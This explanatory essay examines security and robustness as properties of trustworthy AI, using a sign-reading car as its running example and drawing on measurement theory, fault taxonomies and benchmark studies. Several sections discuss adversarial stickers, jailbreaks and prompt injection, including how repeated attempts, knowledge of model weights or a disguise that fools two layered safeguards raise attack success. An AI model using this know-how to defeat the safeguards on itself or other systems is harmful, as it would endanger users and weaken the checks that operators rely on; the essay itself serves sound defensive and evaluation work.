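# Robustness and Security as Properties of Trustworthy AI Systems

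## What do security and robustness mean for an AI system?

Security and robustness are two of the properties that researchers group under the name "trustworthy AI", meaning properties that give people good reason to rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Security is how well the system withstands deliberate attack. Robustness is how well it keeps performing when its inputs or operating conditions change. A single failure can involve both.

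### A misread road sign

A car that reads road signs through a camera might mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Fog may have washed out the image, or someone may have worked out where to put stickers on the sign to make the software fail. The error and the danger to anyone crossing the road are the same in both cases. With fog, an engineer mainly wants to know how much the software's answer changes as the image gets worse. The stickers also involve an attacker, who can search for the most damaging change and try again if it fails.

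The software reads signs using a model, which is a program that turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. Here the input is the camera image, stored as a grid of brightness and colour values, and the output is a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 50", usually with a score for each possible label. Developers collect training data, in this case photographs of signs with the correct labels attached, and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the weights until the model's outputs mostly match those labels. No programmer writes the rule that leads from image to label. The developers then stop changing the weights and install the model in cars, where it has to label images that were not in the training data.

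A perturbation is a change to an input, usually one of limited size. Fog, a scratched lens and a sticker all perturb the image of the sign. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The sign with stickers is an adversarial example if the stickers make the model mislabel it, but the foggy sign is not, even if it gets the same wrong label, because nobody added the fog deliberately.

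In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested a Qualcomm system that detects road signs using a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by laser. The system missed 0.72% of signs in fog and 0.52% in clear weather. In rain and snow it mostly missed a smaller share than in clear weather (0.27% in heavy snow). These figures exclude signs that the system detected but misread. The foggy and clear drives were also different, so the gap of 0.2 percentage points is only a rough guide to how fog affects the view of any one sign.

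Sign-recognition networks do well on clean images but remain vulnerable to attack through printed patches, shadows and interference from natural light, according to *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026). A shadow on a sign may come from a tree or be cast deliberately, and an engineer who has only the image may be unable to tell which.

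### From trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI

An early and influential list of the properties that make a computer system trustworthy appears in *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a National Research Council report by a committee led by Fred Schneider of Cornell University. The report covered networked information systems, such as the telephone network and the internet, and named correctness, security, reliability, safety and survivability as dimensions of trustworthiness. It defined a trustworthy system as one that does what is required and nothing else, despite disruption from its surroundings, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks.

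That definition already covers both deliberate and accidental problems, but it has no separate category for changed inputs. Washington Technology's *What does it all mean?* (1999) reprinted a selection from the report's glossary, which defines security as a collection of safeguards that protect information and the machines processing it, so that a system resists attack. It defines fault tolerance as the ability to keep operating despite hardware or software faults. Robustness is not among the reprinted terms, though software engineers already used the word for a program's ability to cope with invalid input or stressful conditions.

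The committee did not expect the market to supply security on its own, because buyers could judge reliability fairly easily but security risks were hard to quantify, and few people had an incentive to worry about problems that rarely interrupted work. In 2001, two worms (programs that spread themselves between computers), Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft's products. The engineer Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to reconsider using the company's web server. Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Bill Gates, then proposed that the company concentrate on security, privacy, reliability and business practices.

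Gates's memo to all staff followed on 15 January 2002, and The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) carried the full text. Gates told employees to choose security whenever it competed with new features, and named availability, security and privacy as key aspects of what he called trustworthy computing. In the memo, security largely means protecting customers' data from harm and from improper use or modification. Gates also wrote that trustworthiness is "a much broader concept than security".

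Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) extends this tradition to machine learning. Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, had long been involved in this work. She reviewed the 1999 report and spent 2002–2003 at Microsoft Research, measuring the attack surface of Windows, meaning the points where an attacker can get at a system. She later ran the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation, which had been funding research programmes on trust since 2001. Wing wrote that, after two decades of such work, "trustworthy" had come to stand for six properties. For AI she added seven more and left the list open. She phrased each property as a question, and the table shortens most of these questions but gives those for security and robustness in full.

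| Property | Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the system do the right thing? | Trustworthy computing |
| Safety | Does it avoid doing harm? | Trustworthy computing |
| **Security** | "How vulnerable is the system to attack?" | Trustworthy computing |
| Privacy | Does it protect people's identity and data? | Trustworthy computing |
| Availability | Is it running when someone needs it? | Trustworthy computing |
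| Usability | Can people use it easily? | Trustworthy computing |
| Accuracy | How well does it do on new data, compared with the data used to train and test it? | Added for AI |
| **Robustness** | "How sensitive is the system's outcome to a change in the input?" | Added for AI |
| Fairness | Are its outcomes unbiased? | Added for AI |
| Accountability | Who or what is responsible for the outcome? | Added for AI |
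| Transparency | Can an outsider see how the outcome came about? | Added for AI |
| Interpretability or explainability | Can an explanation that people understand justify the outcome? | Added for AI |
| Ethics | Did people collect the data ethically, and will they use the outcome ethically? | Added for AI |

Wing calls the properties in both lists "overlapping" and expects trade-offs among them, such as losing some accuracy to make a model fairer. The lists are the same in Wing's later version of *Trustworthy AI*, published in *Communications of the ACM*.

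Sources word the robustness question less consistently than the security question. *Trustworthy AI*, a set of notes on Wing's lectures compiled by Almahasneh, Garcia and Jelínek, uses the phrase "sensitivity to a small change in the input", which limits the question to nearly identical inputs. *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), a National Academies workshop summary, describes robustness as designing systems whose outputs "change in predictable ways as inputs change". By that standard, a large change in the output can be acceptable if people could have predicted it. Wing's own wording calls for a measure of sensitivity but doesn't specify how much is right for a given task.

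### Why learned systems needed the question about sensitivity

Wing contrasts AI systems with traditional hardware and software. Engineers can describe most of the behaviour of traditional systems in discrete logic, as a machine that moves from one definite state to another. AI systems, especially those that use deep neural networks (models with many layers of weights), are probabilistic. They take inputs from an uncertain world and attach probabilities to their outputs, and their training data are only a sample of what the world can produce. Wing therefore distinguishes available data, which developers have for training and testing, from unseen data, such as the stop sign in fog, which the model must handle later.

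Probability is only part of the reason, and perhaps the smaller part. A sign classifier with fixed weights normally returns the same label for the same image, so its sensitivity to fog does not come from chance variation between runs. The lack of a specification seems to matter more. The 1999 glossary defines correctness as consistency with a specification, which may state the proper output for each input. A programmer can write such a specification for a payroll system, but nobody can write one that covers every image of a stop sign, so developers use examples instead. The examples give the correct output for certain images, and the training procedure determines how the classifier labels the rest.

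The result of that procedure is hard to inspect. Wing compares a deep neural network, crudely by her own account, to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. An engineer will not learn from reading the weights how a little fog changes the label. Someone has to measure the effect or, as Wing hopes will become possible, prove a limit on it.

Measuring accuracy alone does not show whether a model is robust. Accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly, so it depends on which images are in the test. If every test photograph shows a sign on a sunny day, a model can label 99 in 100 correctly and still mislabel most of the same signs in haze. To detect this, a tester has to compare the model's outputs on the same scene with and without haze.

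Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, ran comparisons of this kind on vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and return a written answer. They tested 11 models with 49 kinds of change to the images, such as simulated fog, and left the questions unchanged. One of their two question sets was MMBench, a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on the picture. Severely darkening the MMBench images lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average across nine of the models. A mild blur, like the view through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1 points, although the darkened images look far more damaged to a person. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at their highest setting, and the largest drop for any model was about 34 points.

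These results involved no attacker. They suggest that people cannot judge by eye which changes a learned model will tolerate, which is a practical reason to treat sensitivity as a property in its own right. The models were fairly small and had openly available weights, so the exact numbers may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Attack and input change in one table

Saxena and colleagues study only changes that arise without an attacker, and they describe research on adversarial images as complementary to theirs. Any failure can likewise be classified by whether somebody caused it on purpose, and also by whether the input changed. These two distinctions are independent, so there are four cases.

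| | The input changes | The input does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | Stickers on the sign: security and robustness | Theft of the model's weights: security |
| **No attacker** | Fog in front of the sign: robustness | A hardware fault in the car's computer: neither; reliability and availability cover it |

Security, as Wing defines it, covers the stickers and the theft, while robustness covers the stickers and the fog. The two properties are "overlapping" in the sense that both cover the stickers. Wing does not say which properties overlap, but her examples fit this reading. She cites a well-known experiment with graffiti on a stop sign as evidence that AI systems are brittle, and when discussing robustness she mentions both perturbations from adversarial machine learning and plain rotation and darkening of an image.

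Security can fail while robustness stays intact, as when someone steals a model's weights. The weights are a file, which a thief may obtain through an ordinary break-in. The model in the car still returns the same label for every image as it did before the theft, so no test of robustness would detect the loss. Gates's 2002 account of security, which stresses protecting stored data, fits this case well.

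A hardware fault falls outside both of Wing's questions. If a memory error corrupts some of the weights, or the processor loses power, the car may get a wrong label or none from a perfectly clear image. The older properties of reliability and availability cover such faults, as does fault tolerance in the 1999 glossary. Some official definitions extend robustness to changes in a system's operating conditions, which would include these faults. Intent also affects how a fault is classified. An article in ACM Queue distinguishes everyday causes of hardware failure, such as design faults, power-supply problems and maintenance mistakes, from the hardware Trojan, a device that somebody has designed or modified to serve their own ends rather than the owner's. Corruption of the weights by a Trojan is a security matter, even though the damage may look the same to the driver.

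"Input" in the table means what the model receives while in use. Someone who tampers with the training data is an attacker even if every later image is untouched, so that case belongs with the stolen weights.

A low failure rate is also less reassuring when someone may attack the system. In the tests by Lazar and colleagues, fog occurred in 1,629 of 221,068 driving sequences, about 0.7%. Even a much higher miss rate in fog would barely have changed the overall rate of 0.49%, and a manufacturer can reasonably weigh a rare failure by how often the weather causes it. That weighting doesn't work for stickers, because an attacker who finds a failure can cause it when and where they want. A thief who has the model's weights can also run it privately, as often as necessary, to search for stickers that work.

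## Does security mean that no attack succeeds, or that the system withstands attack?

Wing asks "How vulnerable is the system to attack?", which treats security as a matter of degree, but people who call a system secure often don't say how secure it is. They may mean that it is invulnerable, so that no attack succeeds within a stated threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They may mean only that attackers would spend more on an attack than they would gain from it. Or they may mean that the system is resilient, so that it keeps working under disruption, degrades safely and recovers.

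The maker of a car that reads road signs could make three claims about its security, any one of which could be true while the other two are false. The first is that no sticker smaller than a hand changes how the car labels a stop sign. The second is that finding a sticker that works takes months of skilled labour and earns no money. The third is that the car brakes even if it misreads the sign, because its map shows a junction.

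### What evidence each claim needs

A system is invulnerable if no attack that the threat model allows can succeed. Testing can disprove this with one successful attack but can't prove it, however many attacks fail. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a recent test of prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as an instruction. It succeeded against Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 in none of 129 browser scenarios. Even if each scenario counts as an independent trial, that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of real attacks, but real attackers look for cases that testers left out.

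A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind, but only if its assumptions hold. *The HACMS program* (2017), an account of a research programme on software with such proofs, gives the example of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) with a proof of correctness. John Regehr tested it and other compilers with randomly generated programs. He found bugs in CompCert too, but they were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the description of the hardware that the proof assumed to be correct. Testing that used about six years of processor time found no errors in the part that the proof covered.

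Without a threat model there is nothing definite to prove or test. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* (2026) audited 24 security claims from 12 studies of encryption keys derived from biological material and found 14 unsupported and 10 only partly supported. One recurring reason was the lack of an attacker model. Several studies offered statistics showing that their output looked random, which does not show that an attacker cannot reproduce it.

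Showing that an attack is not worth the effort requires data on how long attackers take, what skill and equipment they use, and what success is worth to them, and such data are scarce. At a 1996 conference on computer assurance, Tomas Olafson presented work with Erland Jonsson in which students tried to break into a system so that the researchers could measure the effort. According to the *Conference Report*, the times to a breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under that distribution, the chance of a breach within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/4), or 22% after one hour and 86% after eight. Such a system is secure, in the economic sense, if what it holds is worth less to an attacker than about four hours of work.

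An attacker has to pay only for the cheapest attack that works, which may be a simple one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared several kinds of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Against Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study, the most effective attack was also the cheapest, and it involved no repeated refinement.

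*Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) combines several definitions of resilience from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines a resilient system as one that reduces the magnitude, impact or duration of disruptive events, including both deliberate attacks and accidents. Such a system keeps its essential functions going, if necessary in a degraded state, and returns to full operation within a time that suits its purpose. A system can meet this definition even if an attack succeeds, so a tester has to let an attack succeed, or simulate a success, and record the damage and the recovery.

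### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists usually divide the harm into three kinds, which are the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, treat security as a composite of these three properties. Confidentiality means that information is not disclosed without authorisation. Integrity, in a security context, means that the system is not altered without authorisation. Availability means that the system is ready to give correct service, here for authorised actions only.

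A thief who copies the sign reader's weights breaches confidentiality, and a saboteur who edits them breaches integrity. Someone who floods the car's computer with data until it stops labelling signs breaches availability. Protecting one of these properties can conflict with protecting another. For example, a computer that shuts down at every hint of intrusion keeps its data confidential but becomes less available to its users.

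Stickers that make a car misread a stop sign are harder to classify. The attacker discloses nothing, leaves the weights alone and does not stop the computer. One could call the wrong label a breach of integrity, because an outsider has put a false value into the system, or a breach of availability, because the car no longer gets correct service. Avižienis and colleagues also offer a single definition of security as the absence of unauthorised access to, or handling of, the system's state. That definition also fits only loosely, because a camera is supposed to take in whatever is in front of it and nobody needs permission to be seen.

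### From fault to error to failure

The stickers fit more easily into another part of the same paper, which describes how faults can lead to errors and errors to failures. A failure occurs when a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error. Faults can be inside or outside the system. An external fault does harm only if the system has a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that lets an external one harm the system.

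In the stop sign example, training has left the model with a tendency to mislabel certain patterns. This tendency is an internal fault, and it stays dormant until such a pattern appears. The stickers are the external fault. Once the model has processed the camera image, the car's computer holds the label "speed limit 50", which is an error. If the car then drives through the junction, the system has failed. If the driving software checks the label against a map and brakes, the error does not cause the car to fail. The classifier has still failed as a component, and its failure is an external fault for the driving software.

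Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight criteria, including whether a fault arises inside or outside the system and whether somebody meant harm. Of the 256 possible combinations, they identify 31 as likely. Malicious faults are either malicious logic, such as viruses and Trojan horses, or intrusion attempts from outside, and an attack is a "malicious external fault". Attacks and accidents can follow the same chain from fault to error to failure. Avižienis and colleagues also note that an intrusion closely resembles a physical disturbance that enters a device where it lacks shielding. Stickers used as an attack and naturally occurring fog are related in much the same way.

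In this taxonomy, robustness is "dependability with respect to external faults", and a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Wing's question about robustness concerns changes to the input, whereas an external fault can also be a cosmic ray that corrupts the weights. Wing also asks about any change in the outcome, while Avižienis and colleagues count only failures. If fog lowers the model's score for "stop" from 0.99 to 0.80 and the car still stops, the outcome has shifted but the system has not failed. Theft of the weights is also outside the taxonomy's definition of robustness, because dependability does not include confidentiality.

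The authors applied all these attributes in a relative, probabilistic sense, since faults are unavoidable and systems are "never totally available, reliable, safe, or secure". But they were doubtful about quantifying the probability for security, and reported that many specialists considered it unfeasible to evaluate security against intentional faults this way because there was no accepted basis in probability theory. AI developers now routinely publish such numbers, which are easy to misread.

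### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

Evaluations usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. A rate of 1% can understate the risk, because an attacker can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, then *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

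| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| **1%** | 9.6% | **63%** | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the success rate falls tenfold, an attacker must therefore try about ten times as often to get the same result. That is a serious obstacle for someone who has to climb up to a road sign each time, but a small one for someone running a script. Where a single success does the damage, as with stolen weights, the 99 failed attempts before it do not reduce the harm.

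The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If they are not, it can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who shows the sign classifier the same failed image a hundred times normally gains nothing, because the classifier gives it the same label each time. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, and one whose account the operator blocks after three tries is less likely to.

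Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once can succeed when repeated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested this by sending unchanged harmful requests many times. The apparent success rate reached 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. It was 50% when another language model judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal review by hand. Any formula that uses *p* therefore depends on who decides what counts as a success. In the same study, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

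Attempts can also succeed or fail together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends one email with hidden instructions to a thousand users whose AI agents summarise their messages. If the email has an independent 1% chance of working on each agent, about ten users will fall victim, and at least one almost certainly will. If instead all the agents respond identically and the email has a 1% chance of working on them, there is a 99% chance that nobody falls victim and a 1% chance that everybody does. The expected number of victims is ten in both cases, but an operator would need to prepare for them very differently.

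The same issue arises with layers of defence. Anthropic describes one safeguard that inspects data entering the model and another that can block the model's actions, so an attack has to defeat both. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. That figure could be as high as 10% if the same way of disguising an attack works against both safeguards.

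Finally, *p* can vary between targets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent and *p* were the same for every target, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. They were probably lower because some targets are much harder than others. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding against half of all targets and no chance against the rest, the average for one attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded against 43% of targets, compared with 63% if *p* were 1% for every target, and the share can never pass 50%.

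*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) worked out this effect in general and checked it on jailbreaking data for 159 harmful requests. The results for each request followed the formula. For most models, the average over all requests rose much more slowly, because a minority of requests had extremely small chances of success. An early version of Meta's Llama 3 was an exception. Every request succeeded against it within the permitted number of tries, and its average rose faster. A model whose average rises slowly can therefore still be defeated quickly on the easy requests, which an attacker would choose if free to do so.

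### How to measure resilience

Attack success rates measure only how often attacks succeed, so measuring resilience requires tracking what happens afterward. Three quantities cover most of resilience: how much performance the system loses under attack, how long it takes someone to detect the attack, and how long the system takes to recover.

One can combine the size and duration of a performance drop by adding up the lost performance over time. Suppose a fleet of cars normally reads 99% of signs correctly. An attack lowers this to 60%, the operator notices after two hours and switches the cars to stored map data that are right 90% of the time, and engineers restore normal service four hours later. The loss is 39 points for two hours and 9 points for four, or 114 point-hours. In a second fleet, the same attack lowers accuracy only to 90%, but nobody notices for three days. Its loss is 9 points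 for 72 hours, or 648 point-hours, which is greater than the first fleet's even though its model is more robust.

Detection is hard to measure for learned systems. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that a system signals to its users from failures that it does not, and a system that confidently misreads a sign fails without signalling it. An operator can calculate an average time to detection only from attacks that somebody detected, so the figure makes the system look better than it is. Testers can avoid this problem by injecting faults themselves, because they then know when each one began. They can also measure what the taxonomy calls coverage, the probability that a protective mechanism works given that a fault has occurred, but only for the kinds of faults they thought to inject.

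How to measure the severity of an attack depends on what the attacker damaged. Avižienis and colleagues suggest the length of the outage for availability, and the extent of the corruption and the ability to recover from it for integrity. For confidentiality they suggest the type of information disclosed, and they don't mention recovery. An engineer can restore corrupted weights from a backup in minutes, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a copied file. Resilience is therefore a weak substitute for prevention when an attack could expose secrets, and the same is true when it could injure people.

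### Does resilience excuse known weaknesses?

A sceptic may suspect that "resilience" lets a developer sell a system with a known weakness and point to its monitoring team when asked. The suspicion has some basis, since Avižienis and colleagues note that a vulnerability can result from a deliberate choice to limit or omit protections for economic reasons or ease of use. The developer saves money, while other people suffer the harm that occurs before an attack is detected. A pedestrian hit by a car in the first hour of an attack is not helped if the system recovers an hour later. Buyers may not notice what the developer has left out because, as the 1999 committee on trustworthy systems observed, they find security risks hard to quantify.

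Invulnerability is rarely achievable, because developers cannot find every fault and a repair can introduce a new one. Avižienis and colleagues therefore argue for combining fault avoidance, which aims at systems without faults, with fault acceptance, which means learning to live with the faults that remain. The Decoder reports Opus 5's clean result but also notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A developer that believed its system was invulnerable would also have little reason to prepare for a breach, and its users would be worse off when one came.

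This reply seems right about weaknesses that nobody knows of or knows how to remove. It does not excuse a developer that could have fixed a known weakness at reasonable cost. Between those cases, much depends on what "acceptable" means in the definition of dependability, and on who decides. Avižienis and colleagues want a specification that states how frequent and how severe failures may be, for named classes of faults and a given environment of use. If the developer publishes those limits before release, it cannot quietly change them after an attack.

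An assurance case could then give the reasons to believe that the system stays within the limits. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (2010) describes an assurance case as a structure in which arguments tie each claim to objective evidence, including negative claims such as the absence of a particular weakness. A developer that leaves a known weakness in place cannot claim its absence, so it would have to argue openly that the harm before detection is tolerable and support that argument with recovery tests.

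## How is sensitivity to a change in the input measured?

The answer to Wing's question about robustness, "How sensitive is the system's outcome to a change in the input?", is a quantity. To calculate it, an engineer has to decide how to measure the size of an input change, how to measure its effect on the outcome, and how to combine the results across the possible changes. Researchers make these decisions differently, so a model that is robust by one measure can be fragile by another.

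### How large is a change?

A sign classifier receives an image as a list of brightness values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) in the examples below. A perturbation, written δ, is a list of the same length that gives the amount added to each value. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, describes three distances that researchers use to express the size of δ as a single number. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of values that change.

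| Change to an image of 1,000 values | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.16 | 1,000 |
| A sticker turns ten values from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 |

The brightening and the sticker are equally large under L2, but the sticker is ten times larger under L∞ and a hundred times smaller under L0. A test that allows every change up to an L∞ distance of 0.1 therefore includes faint changes across the whole image but not the sticker, so a model that passes it may still fail on stickers.

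None of the three distances matches what people see. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, sliding it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest possible change by all three distances, yet a person would see the same stripes. Wing separates perturbations with a limited norm (size measured by a distance like these) from "semantic" ones such as rotation, and considers robustness to the latter the more interesting goal. For a rotation, the angle is a more natural measure of size than L∞, L2 or L0.

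### How much does the output change?

Let f(x) be the score a model gives for "stop" on image x. The score's sensitivity to a perturbation δ of that image is |f(x + δ) − f(x)| / ‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the size of δ by the chosen distance. If haze changes an image by 2 in L2 distance and lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.80, the sensitivity is 0.19 / 2, or about 0.1 per unit. A different image, or a different perturbation of the same size, can give a very different figure.

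The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity across all images and perturbations. It is the smallest number L for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′, so the score f never changes by more than L per unit of change in the input. If the model answers "stop" whenever the score is above a threshold, and an image's score is above it by m, then no perturbation smaller than m / L can change the answer.

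A Lipschitz constant means little without the margin. Multiplying every score and the threshold by 0.01 makes the constant a hundred times smaller, but it shrinks the margins just as much and the model gives the same answers. A large constant does not prove that a model is fragile either, because a single steep region is enough to produce it, possibly among images that no camera would take. The constant also has to apply to a score, because a label jumps from "stop" to "speed limit 50" with nothing in between, and no finite constant can limit how fast it changes.

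An engineer can measure how sensitive a model f is to a change δ in one image x by taking an average or a maximum. Average-case sensitivity is the mean of |f(x + δ) − f(x)| when δ is drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as the noise of a particular camera. Worst-case sensitivity is the largest value of |f(x + δ) − f(x)| over all δ of size ε or less, where the tester sets the limit ε. The two can differ greatly, even for a very simple model.

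### A score over 1,000 inputs

For example, a model might multiply each of 1,000 input values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results to get a score. It outputs "stop" if the score is above zero. For a certain image the score is 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. If every input value then changes by 0.1, either up or down, each change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, up if the change has the same sign as the weight and down if the signs differ.

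If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the movements in the score cancel out. The total movement has a standard deviation of √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. For the score to fall by 0.5, at least 750 of the 1,000 tosses would have to lower it, but the expected number is 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, the probability of this is below e^(−125), or about 5 in 10^55, so random noise of this size will in practice never change the answer.

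Someone who knows the weights can choose each direction to lower the score. All 1,000 movements then add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0, the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the model no longer outputs "stop". The random change and the chosen change differ only in their signs and have the same size by every distance above (0.1 in L∞, 3.16 in L2 and 1,000 in L0).

The Lipschitz constant gives the worst case directly. For a linear score and the L∞ distance, it is the sum of the absolute weights, here 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The margin divided by the constant is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, so a well-chosen change of just over 0.05 to each value can flip the answer. If the signs of the changes were random, each value would have to change by about 1.6 for the standard deviation of the score's change to reach 0.5, and 1.6 is more than the whole range from black to full brightness.

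With n inputs whose weights are equal in size, the worst-case movement grows in proportion to n and the typical random movement in proportion to √n, so the worst case is √n times as large. The factor would be about 32 for 1,000 inputs and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

Deep neural networks are not linear, so these figures do not carry over exactly. But for a small enough change to a given image, a typical network's score changes roughly linearly, and the same gap can appear. Testing with random noise, however long, therefore reveals little about the worst case. It can still be the right test for a manufacturer concerned mainly with weather, whereas research on attacks measures the worst case.

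### A different answer or a worse one?

A change in the output is not always a loss of performance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines three quantities that show the difference. In the table, f(x) is the label the model gives to image x, y is the correct label, P is a probability over images, and E is an average over kinds of change.

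| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption robustness | E[P(f(c(x)) = y)] | Average accuracy under corruptions c, such as fog |
| Perturbation robustness | E[P(f(ε(x)) = f(x))] | Average chance that the label stays the same under slight changes ε |
| Adversarial robustness | min P(f(x + δ) = y), for ‖δ‖ < b | Accuracy under the worst change smaller than b |

As written, the adversarial formula applies a single δ to all images. An attacker can often choose a new δ for each image, which can only lower the accuracy or leave it the same.

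Perturbation robustness compares a model's answer with its own answer to the original image, while corruption robustness and adversarial robustness compare it with the correct label. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly in clear air and 70 correctly in haze. The haze may have made 15 right answers wrong, made 5 wrong answers right, and replaced 5 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Accuracy has fallen by only 10 points, but 25 answers have changed. A model can also be perfectly stable without being useful, for example if it labels every image "stop".

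Altering a real model can also improve its results on one kind of measure while worsening them on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared VGG-19, an image classifier, with a version that used batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers. That version was more accurate on corrupted images, but its labels were less stable under slight changes. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, one small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, was slightly more accurate on a set of 532 difficult reasoning questions when the images were damaged. The average gain across 133 settings was about half a percentage point. With so few questions, this may well be chance, but it shows why sensitivity to a change and loss of accuracy need to be measured separately.

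Wing asks about the outcome, so a literal answer would count all 25 changed labels in the example. Much of the technical literature would count only the 10 lost points. Tocchetti and colleagues describe both adversarial and natural robustness as the ability to maintain performance, though their general definition concerns errors in a model's parameters (its weights) rather than changes in its input. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, cite a definition of robustness as the difference in correctness between a perturbed and an unperturbed system. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, however, argues that measuring robustness by accuracy lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a measure taken from posterior agreement, a theory of model validation.

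Performance seems the better measure when people will act on the answers, because an answer that stays wrong when the input changes doesn't help a driver. Stability has the practical advantage that it can be measured without knowing the correct labels. For example, the operator of a fleet of cars can add slight noise to millions of unlabelled camera images and count how often the model's label changes.

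### Stating the target, the change and the tolerance

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue that calling something "robust" is incomplete without saying what it is robust to. A full statement names a target that should remain stable, a modifier that may change, a domain of allowed changes to the modifier, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. In their notation, a target T is robust to a modifier M if d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in the domain. Here "do(M) = m" means that someone or something sets the modifier to m, d measures distance, and α is the tolerance.

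In the linear model above, the target is the score and the modifier is the input. If the domain contains every change of up to 0.1 per value and the tolerance is 0.5, the model is not robust, because one of these changes moves the score by 1.0. If the domain contains only changes of up to 0.04 per value, no change can move the score by more than 0.4, and the same model is robust.

Freiesleben and Grote let the application determine the tolerance and the domain. They would allow less movement in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They also think it makes little sense for the domain to include every possible change, since any model performs worse under some conditions. A claim that a system is "robust" is therefore incomplete if it leaves out the tolerance and domain, and false if it is meant to cover every possible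 change.

The target can be something other than accuracy. One of Freiesleben and Grote's running examples is a model that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images. A hospital may want the model's accuracy to hold up on X-ray machines from other manufacturers. It may also want an individual prediction not to depend on a feature that has no medical meaning, or want the explanation that accompanies the prediction to be stable. Some explanations are saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the answer. Freiesleben and Grote cite research in which slight noise greatly altered such maps. Other research found that the maps stayed stable when the model itself changed, which is a bad sign because an explanation of a model ought to change when the model does.

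Under their definition, a single change within the domain that moves the target beyond the tolerance makes the robustness claim false, however rare that change may be. They contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by how likely it is. The target itself can still be an average. If the target is average accuracy and the modifier is the weather, a few misread signs in fog do not make the claim false as long as average accuracy in fog stays within the tolerance. But the definition rules out averaging over kinds of weather, because good results in snow would then make up for bad ones in fog.

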